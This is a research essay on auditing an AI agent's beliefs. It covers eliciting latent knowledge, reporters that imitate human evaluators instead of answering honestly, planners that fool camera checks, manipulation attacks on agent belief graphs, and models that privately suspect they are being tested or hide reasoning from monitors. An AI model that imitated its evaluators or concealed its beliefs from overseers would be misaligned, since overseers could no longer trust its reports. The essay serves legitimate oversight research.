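
A record could include entries for tests that are impossible to run, but the overseer couldn't score them. If no trace remains of whether the gem was in the vault at noon yesterday, nobody can check the agent's belief about it. Similarly, nobody can give a patient one treatment and also find out what another treatment would have done for the same patient at the same moment.

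In other cases the overseer receives the observation but can't interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a person. Both have the same data, but only the drone can use it to work out the shapes and distances of the objects around it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of someone who reads a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. A record could contain perfectly calibrated predictions of every laser reading, and its reader could still be unable to tell whether the drone expects to hit a wall.

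### Training a reporter to answer questions

If the tests don't cover a fact, the overseer might ask the agent about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the problem of getting a truthful answer "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example is the SmartVault, an AI system that protects a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. These are predictions of camera tests, so the SmartVault has the same blind spot as the record above. A planner then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and swapping the diamond for a fake could look as good as protecting it.

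Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must often infer what is really happening to predict the footage. They therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

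The difficulty is that two very different reporters give the same answers in training. The direct translator is an honest reporter that finds the predictor's own conclusion and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| Situation | Predictor's probability that the diamond is there | Honest reporter | Reporter that imitates an evaluator |
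|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view, camera working | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Thief carries it past the camera | 0.01 | No | No |
| Thief leaves a perfect fake, unseen | 0.01 | No | Yes |

Only cases from the first two rows can appear in the training data, because people would label cases from the third row wrongly. If they label some of those cases by mistake, the imitating reporter fits the data better than the honest one.

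Christiano and colleagues try several ways to favor the honest reporter and find a possible failure for each. One is to prefer simple reporters, since imitating a person seems to require a complete model of how that person thinks. But the honest reporter needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and that dictionary could grow without limit as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. Another is to penalize reporters that depend on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. This could fail if a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be safe. A reporter could therefore give the evaluator's answer before the predictor has worked out the true one.

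Christiano and colleagues chose these worst cases because they want a method that works no matter how capable the predictor becomes. The cases don't show that ordinary training would usually produce the imitating reporter.

### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a theorem about this problem. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and one is the reward that training optimizes. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in the distribution of the variables.

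Their first result is encouraging. Under some technical conditions, a capable enough agent that observes enough to identify the right answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honest ones, provided the evaluator knows the truth. The impossibility theorem concerns what happens when the evaluator sometimes doesn't. It assumes the following:

- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and a question refers to one of them without ambiguity.
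- The reward depends only on what the developers can observe, and it goes to answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake on the training distributions but does on at least one other.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions, so it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

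The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer the evaluator will give. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behavior is optimal for both goals there. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent training method may produce it. When the agent later meets a situation where the evaluator is wrong, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

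The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Real training methods favor some equally successful solutions over others, and the theorem gives no probability that they will produce the bad one. The theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but honest agents might still be common in practice. A companion theorem is more worrying. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, as human evaluators do, then every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

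The definition of honesty is also too weak for a belief record. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to the gem being there and one that assigns 0.99 both answer honestly if they say it is there.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which solution a model learns by telling it how reliable its evaluator is. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. One version received a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility. When the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that never occurred in training, this version wrongly accepted the user's answer in 21.6% of cases, compared with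 47.9% without labels.

But only six of the nine labeled runs learned to respond strongly to the label, although the runs differed only in random seed. The training setup evidently did not determine whether a run would learn this, much as the theorem assumes. The experiment also used sums that anyone can check, and some training labels already described evaluators who rewarded correct answers more than agreement. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about facts that no evaluator can check.

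Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes. In one early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know that the evaluators believed the ball was in the hand, they can treat the praise as a reward for grasping, not for what the hand actually did. This would make some misleading feedback useful, but Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can model an evaluator's beliefs exactly.

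### Whether reading the internals avoids the theorem

The theorem covers training methods that depend only on the agent's behavior. These methods use the situation, the agent's policy, the developers' observations and the reward, but no activations. The theorem does not extend to feedback based on a network's internals, which Friedl and colleagues mention as future work, so it matters how an overseer obtains each entry in the record.

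Some entries come directly from the network's own predictions. No evaluator labels them, so there is no evaluator to imitate and the theorem doesn't apply. But these entries can only be about tests the network predicts.

An entry such as "the gem is there: 0.1" usually comes from a probe, which the overseer has to train on cases with known answers. The network's activations may encode both whether the gem is there and whether a viewer would think so. If the two agree in every labeled case, a probe that tracks either one will get a perfect score. The same ambiguity arose with the SmartVault's reporter, which also had full access to the predictor's computation. A linear probe is too simple to model a human observer by itself, but a language model trained on human writing may already represent what people would believe, and the probe would only have to read out that representation.

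An overseer with access to the internals could also use belief patching to change the probed quantity from "present" to "gone" and check what it encodes. If the quantity encodes the network's belief about the gem, the prediction for "open the vault and look, see the gem" should fall, while the predicted footage stays the same. If it encodes what a viewer would believe, the network should instead change its prediction of whether a guard watching the screen raises the alarm. This check works only if the network predicts the outcome of some test on which the two interpretations differ, so patching has the same limit as the record.

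The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, has the narrower goal of distinguishing cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay. An overseer who could do this would know when to distrust the camera tests, even without a probe for the diamond itself.

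### How far behavior fixes an agent's beliefs

The overseer might be able to infer the hidden belief from what the agent does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an inference can establish. They define a belief as a probability statement derived from the agent's internal model. They generously assume that the agent exactly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the overseer has observed it.

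In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure, which is either high or low, also affects the result. Two internal models fit everything the overseer has seen. The overseer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure high. The table gives the probability of a good result, calculated from the two models' equations.

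| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on the second drug, model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on the second drug, model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with either model prefers treatment 1 for the observed patients. For the new patients, an AI with model 1 still prefers it, but an AI with model 2 switches to the other treatment. The observations limit the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, when it could otherwise be anything from −1 to 1. The narrower range still includes both positive and negative values, so the AI could choose either treatment.

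Bellot and colleagues prove several results of this kind. If the agent knows that something about the patients has changed and the overseer doesn't know how, the overseer can't rule out any choice from the agent's past behavior. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible choices. If the agent is optimizing some measure of its own, and the overseer knows nothing about how that measure relates to the one in the data, the overseer again can't rule out any choice.

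Beliefs about fairness and harm can depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, an overseer might ask whether the agent believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The differences consistent with the agent's behavior cover a range of width 1 that always includes zero, so behavior can never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

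Harm is partly constrained. A treatment harms a patient if it fails and the alternative would have worked. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, treatment 1 could harm anywhere from none to 40% of the patients. In general, the harm is at least the alternative's success rate minus the treatment's, and at most the smaller of the alternative's success rate and the treatment's failure rate. (The formula in the paper has the treatment's success rate in place of its failure rate. If both treatments always worked, that formula would give a harm of 1, when the true harm is zero.)

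These limits are compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that a general agent's choices reveal its environment's dynamics, because the two results assume different evidence. Richens and colleagues give the agent a long series of specially designed goals, which act like extra tests, while Bellot and colleagues assume that the overseer can only observe the agent pursuing one goal. A predictive record could also supply the missing evidence. For example, an entry for "fix the blood pressure, give treatment 1, see a good result" would distinguish the two models, because it would be 0.8 under model 1 and 0.4 under model 2. No such entry settles the questions about fairness and harm to individuals, because answering them requires comparing outcomes that cannot both occur.

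### When the agent's concepts are different

So far the agent and the overseer have both had a concept of the gem being in the vault. Friedl and colleagues assume this explicitly, but an agent might represent the same world differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that stores what is at each point in space. It has no entry for "in the vault", but someone could work out whether the gem is there by checking the points inside the walls. They worry more about networks whose internal concepts have no short explanation in human terms.

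In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a translation must exist between the latent variables of two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them differently. Suppose one inspector visits the vault in the morning and another in the evening, and nobody moves the gem in between. Each inspection alone reveals whether the gem is there. Suppose also that the agent's latent variables fully explain why the two results agree, so that once the variables' values are known, one result gives no further information about the other. Then those variables must determine whether the gem is there, whatever else they represent. Otherwise the two inspections would share information that the variables don't account for.

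The condition that each observation alone reveals the fact is also necessary. An agent could use only the morning's result, or only the evening's, as its latent variable. If that result did not determine a concept, the concept could not be translated into the agent's terms.

Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds despite small errors, which makes it relevant to real agents. But it helps least in the cases where the overseer most needs help, such as looped footage. That footage doesn't reveal whether the gem is there, so the condition fails for that observation. The guarantee covers facts that leave clear evidence in at least two places. It establishes only that a translation exists and doesn't provide a way to find it.

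*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes searching for a map between the states of two models. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. Because this method judges translations by their predictions, it can't distinguish between states that lead to the same predictions.

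### From predictions to statements

Even with shared concepts, an overseer has to turn a list of numbers into statements about what the agent believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should aim at such statements. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network doesn't show whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The overseer also needs to know whether the system believes a statement, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

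Chalmers proposes a thought log, which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be infinite, because a system that believes A arguably also believes "A or B" for every possible B, so the log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

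In a predictive record, an entry of 0.9 for "open the vault and look, see the gem" means that the agent gives a 90% probability to seeing the gem if someone looks. Whether the agent believes the gem is there depends on its other beliefs. An agent that is sure a thief has left a perfect fake also gives a high probability to seeing a gem, and an overseer who read that entry as a belief about the real gem would conclude the opposite of what the agent believes. As with the two models of the upset baby, the overseer needs the agent's model as well as the record to tell what the agent believes about a hidden fact.

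Like Herrmann and Levinstein, Chalmers considers both what information an internal state carries and how the system uses it. Probes need a separate set of known answers for each statement, so they can't discover a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Tools that translate activations into text are more open-ended, but the overseer has to check the translation. Some of an agent's beliefs may not be expressible in any human language, and Chalmers suggests that a log might need new notation for them.

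Once the record consists of statements, an overseer can also check whether their probabilities are logically consistent. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) uses an ontology, a formal list of how concepts are related, to limit which probabilities can occur together. Every cup is a container, so an agent that gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 and "container" only 0.6 is incoherent. The paper's method repairs such cases by moving the probabilities to values that satisfy the rules. If the repair changes them as little as possible in squared distance, both become 0.75. This may be a good way to improve a perception system, but an overseer should keep the original numbers, because the repaired ones no longer show that the agent was incoherent.

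### Why aims are missing from the record

Unlike the chess log, which contained goals as well as judgments, a predictive state contains no goals. For example, two robots in the vault could have the same history and the same model of the world even if one wants to protect the gem and the other wants to steal it.

| Entry | Guard robot | Thief robot |
|---|---|---|
| Open the case, see the gem | 0.9 | 0.9 |
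| Lift the gem, hear the alarm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The robot lifts the gem when it is next alone | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The first two rows are ordinary tests, and the robots agree about them. The reason is that a test's prediction treats its actions as given. Over two steps, the probability of what the robot does and observes has two factors:

P(a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ | h) = [π(a₁ | h) × π(a₂ | h a₁ o₁)] × p(a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ | h)

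The factor in brackets is the robot's policy, which gives the probability of each action. The last factor is the prediction of the test. A predictive state keeps only the last factor, so the policy can change completely without changing the record. Friedl and colleagues also separate the two, since their diagrams specify the probabilities of everything except the agent's decisions. Adding expected rewards to the record doesn't fix this, because the overseer chooses which reward to include, and the thief may predict the guard's reward without wanting it.

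The third row differs because it treats the robot's own action as something to predict. When a record includes such entries, histories that lead to different plans no longer count as equivalent. A language model that acts by writing text is a natural example, because the network that generates its text also assigns a probability to each possible continuation. An overseer could ask for the probability of a particular action in a given situation, including one that hasn't happened yet.

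Predicted actions reveal an agent's plans more directly than its aims. A robot that wants to steal the gem would lift it when alone, but so would one that wants to rescue it from a fire. To distinguish rescue from theft, the record must include predictions for a night without a fire. If two aims lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, the record can't distinguish them, for the same reason that camera tests can't distinguish a present gem from a missing one. Probes are of limited help here because, as Chalmers points out, training them requires independent information about the system's goals.

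Unlike the gem, the robot's actions are usually visible to the overseer. Entries about them are therefore among the easiest to score, except those about actions the robot would take only in situations that have not yet come up.

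## Written belief logs kept outside the network

With a predictive record, the overseer has to infer what the agent thinks is in the vault. A written log contains an explicit statement, such as "the gem is in the vault", in a file anyone can open. However, the overseer needs a reason to think the statement describes what the network believes.

### A graph of statements and their sources

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing an agent's beliefs in a graph outside the language model. By "belief" they mean only a commitment, based on evidence, that the system stores and lets influence its actions. Each node of the graph is a statement with five entries:

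- Strength is how firmly the agent holds the belief.
- Uncertainty is how unsettled the question is. A strength of 0.5 could come from a hundred conflicting reports or from none, and this entry could tell the two cases apart.
- Evidence is a trail of links to whatever supports the belief.
- Source reliability is how far the agent should trust where the evidence came from.
- Vulnerability is how easily framing or pressure could shift the belief.

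When a message arrives, a language model turns it into a proposed change to the graph and marks the passages that support the change. A program then traces the evidence to its origins and treats messages with the same origin as dependent. For example, three independent reports that are each right 75% of the time put the odds that a door is locked at 27 to 1, but three copies of one report leave them at 3 to 1. Finally, the program accepts the change, shrinks it, holds it until someone can verify it, or rejects it. The largest change in strength it allows is

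limit = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty entry, r measures signs of pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η sets the overall scale.

Suppose the agent believes with strength 0.9 that the gem is in the vault, u is 0.2 and η is 1. It reads a signed inventory record (Q = 0.9, r = 0.1) that someone moved the gem, and the model's proposed change is to lower the strength by 0.6. The limit is 0.65, so the strength falls to 0.3. If the agent instead reads an urgent, unsupported email with the same claim (Q = 0.3, r = 0.8), the limit is 0.048 and the strength falls only to about 0.85. Oddly, if u were 0.9, even the inventory record could change the strength by only 0.08, although good evidence should usually move an uncertain agent the most.

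The graph keeps the sources that a minimal summary can lose, but it may not show what the network believes. After reading the urgent email, the network may fully believe it while the graph still records 0.85. If the agent acts on the network's beliefs without using the graph, the record is wrong in the cases where manipulation worked. An overseer should therefore keep the proposed change next to the accepted one.

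Li and colleagues propose a design and report preliminary tests of a prototype. One test used 1,013 requests with images and text that invite a model to deceive. An automatic judge rated 67.9% of the undefended model's responses unsafe. With the graph's checks, 8.2% of the cases still produced an unsafe response, and the checks wrongly blocked 2.5% of 1,013 harmless cases. A language model that judged the updates without a graph let only 3.7% through but blocked 25% of the harmless cases.

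Another test gave an agent four rounds of messages. Some attacks repeated a claim from a single origin, and others changed a belief gradually through a trusted source.

| Defense | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source information | 20 | 10 |
| Graph without checks for shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |
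| Full graph | 0 | 0 |

The attacks closely matched the two checks that the fourth row leaves out, so the full graph's perfect score may not carry over to other attacks. The agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models. In a separate test, the graph stopped all 400 attacks through tools and memory, but so did a simple list of trusted tools. All these tests measure whether the graph keeps out bad updates, not whether it matches the model's own beliefs.

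### Recorded beliefs in a game of Werewolf

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a written belief log with agents' actions. The agents, all running the language model deepseek-chat, played 1,080 games of Werewolf. Three of the nine players are werewolves, who know each other and choose someone to kill each night. The other six, the good side, try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. One of the six, the witch, can poison a player.

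A program outside the model recorded how likely each player should think it was that every other player had each role. It used only information that the player could see, and updated the log-odds after events such as claims, votes and deaths:

change in log-odds = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source

Suppose the recorded probability that a player is a werewolf is 0.375, and another player accuses them. If the weight and direction are both 1, the accusation raises the probability to 0.57 when the accuser's credibility is 0.8, and to 0.42 when it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose these factors by hand and call the rule a heuristic, inspired by Bayes' rule but without its guarantees.

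In the main comparison, every player in 200 games saw a summary of its recorded beliefs, such as its top suspects, and was told to treat these beliefs as a subjective signal. In another 200 games with the same random seeds, players saw no summary. The good side won 39.0% of games with the summaries and 20.5% without them. Its result changed from a loss to a win for 58 seeds when the summaries were shown, and from a win to a loss for 21, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance.

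| Who saw the recorded beliefs | Games | Good side's win rate | Top suspect was a werewolf | Action targeted the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 89.9% | 9.2% |

The 68.6% overstates how well the log identified werewolves, because werewolves already know their teammates. When only the good side had the log, its top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. On average, it gave werewolves a probability only 0.043 higher than everyone else. When everyone had the log, the average squared error was 0.160, compared with 0.234 for a player on the good side who gave each of the eight others a probability of 0.375 at the start. The werewolves' inside knowledge probably lowered the 0.160 too.

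The witch also made fewer irreversible mistakes with the log. It poisoned good players 4 times, compared with 22 without the log, mostly because it used the poison in 11 games instead of 29. It poisoned a werewolf seven times in each condition. These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What an agreement of 0.21 means

When everyone saw the log, players targeted their top recorded suspect in only about 21% of the relevant decisions. An overseer who used the log to predict a player's next target would usually have been wrong.

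Some of this disagreement is harmless. A werewolf's top suspect is normally a teammate, whom it has good reason to spare. The good players' recorded suspicions were often nearly equal. If a player's top three suspects are at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 and it votes for the third, the vote counts as a complete miss under this measure, although the belief–action gap would be close to zero. The measure also does not capture subtler uses of the log, such as ruling someone out or speaking more cautiously.

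Even so, the log is weak evidence of what the players believed. Handwritten rules produced it, and the program can keep the same log for players who never see it. The language model may form a different impression from the same conversation. Even high agreement between the two wouldn't show that the log records the model's beliefs, because two readers of the same conversation will often suspect the same person. An overseer can still use the log as a second opinion to find decisions worth examining. To treat it as the player's own opinion, the overseer would have to compare it with the model's stated or decoded probabilities, then change the log and see whether the player's choices change.

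Gao and colleagues leave the cause of the extra wins open, partly because agreement was so low. If the log helped its readers find werewolves, giving it only to the good side should have helped the good side most. Giving it only to the werewolves helped more, although that difference could be chance. Players in the comparison games also received a prompt designed for the log, with the log's contents removed, which may have made them play worse than they would have with an ordinary prompt.

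Gao and colleagues propose two further experiments. One would use a prompt that never had a place for beliefs, and the other would keep the log's format but shuffle its contents. If players won as often with a shuffled log, the cause would be the log's presence, not its information.

They also tried telling players more forcefully to follow the log, playing 80 games with each version of the prompt. Agreement rose only from 0.250 to 0.280, and the good side's win rate fell from 0.412 to 0.362, which is well within chance variation. When they repeated the main condition with more games running at once, the win rate was 0.300 instead of 0.390. The model made no more errors in these games, so the win rate may vary considerably between batches.

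### An agent that has to read its own reports

The Werewolf players may have had little use for the log because they could also read the conversation. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) deals with a similar problem in an agent that reports its own beliefs.

The agent moved through five virtual rooms, looking for a duck with a particular made-up name. Four identical ducks stood in the four outer rooms, and their names had a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials. At each step the agent output a message about which room each named duck was in, and received that message as part of its next input. The message barely changed the agent's behavior, because its memory already contained the same information.

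Roy and colleagues solved this by sometimes resetting the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, while keeping the latest message. The agent could then use what it had learned only by reading the message. They tried three training goals for the agent after a reset:

- Earn as much reward as possible.
- Choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact.
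- Reconstruct the lost memory.

One experiment tested whether the agent used its reports by inserting a message that gave a random room as the duck's location and checking whether the agent went there. When the message was a set of four room choices, one for each duck, agents trained to earn reward, match actions, or reconstruct memory all followed it much more often than an agent that merely received its own messages. When the message was a sentence about one duck, training for reward worked best, training to match actions worked moderately well, and training to reconstruct memory barely worked.

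For an audit, the main weakness is that Roy and colleagues also reset the agent's memory during the test. The agent followed the report when it had no memory to rely on, but it might ignore the same report when its memory is intact, as it normally would be. The agent also learned what to report from the ducks' true locations, so developers would need to know the correct answers during training, as they would for a probe.

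### Translating activations into text

Causal self-talk has to be part of training, but an overseer can try to translate the activations of an already trained language model into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* with two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate. This goal doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then discourage large departures from that style.

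The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The rest could include beliefs missing from the description, so the text isn't a complete record. But it can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to probe for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

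Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions sometimes showed signs that Claude suspected a test when Claude didn't say so. These signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 26% of the time on a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, but they are higher in tests than in real conversations, as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the signs became less common when they made the tests more realistic.

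In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description would change the model's output. They took a description of Claude's activations as it planned a rhyme and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Failures could mean that the description was wrong, or that the plan was also stored in other layers or at other tokens.

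The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. One quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the input. A false detail can survive training if it still helps the second copy recover roughly the right activation. An overseer can check claims about the input against the transcript, but has no similar check for claims about beliefs. Claims that recur at neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so an overseer may have to save the method for important moments, such as just before an irreversible action. Other tools could provide a cross-check. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results in *Circuits Updates* from an improved linear method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers.

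Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found translation into text tractable. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, a log based only on an agent's written reasoning will miss more and more of what the agent thinks.

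### An entry that combines both kinds of record

An overseer can store predictions and written statements side by side. The agent in the vault, for example, might produce this entry on the night of the drilling:

| Field | Entry | Audit requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Run 118, step 412, 02:14 | Entries can be checked afterwards |
| Evidence | Microphone: drilling at 02:09, silent since 02:12. Camera: the same 40 seconds keep repeating | Nothing the predictions depend on is missing |
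| Tests and predictions | Wait, see the gem on camera: 1.00. Open the vault and look, see the gem: 0.10. Source: the network's own predictions | The record reports the agent's beliefs, omits nothing and can be checked |
| Written statement | "The picture is a loop. The gem is probably gone." Source: translated activations, unconfirmed | An overseer can read it |
| Action taken | Called a security officer (probability 0.93). After patching the 0.10 to 0.90 in a copy of the agent: 0.08 | The agent acts on the record |
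| Later outcome | Officer opened the vault at 02:31 and found no gem. Squared error: 0.01 | Entries can be checked afterwards |

The evidence field preserves the reasons for the belief. It also lets the overseer run the completeness test on nights with the same predictions but different evidence.

The written statement makes the entry quick to read, but the overseer shouldn't rely on it alone. If the statement were "the gem is safe" and the prediction next to it were 0.10, the overseer would have reason to investigate both. The probability in the action field lets the overseer correct for the agent's influence on which tests are scored.

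The system should save the original entry at 02:14 and add the patch result and the outcome later as separate, dated lines. If the agent could edit its prediction after the officer's visit, the squared error would no longer measure what the agent believed at 02:14.
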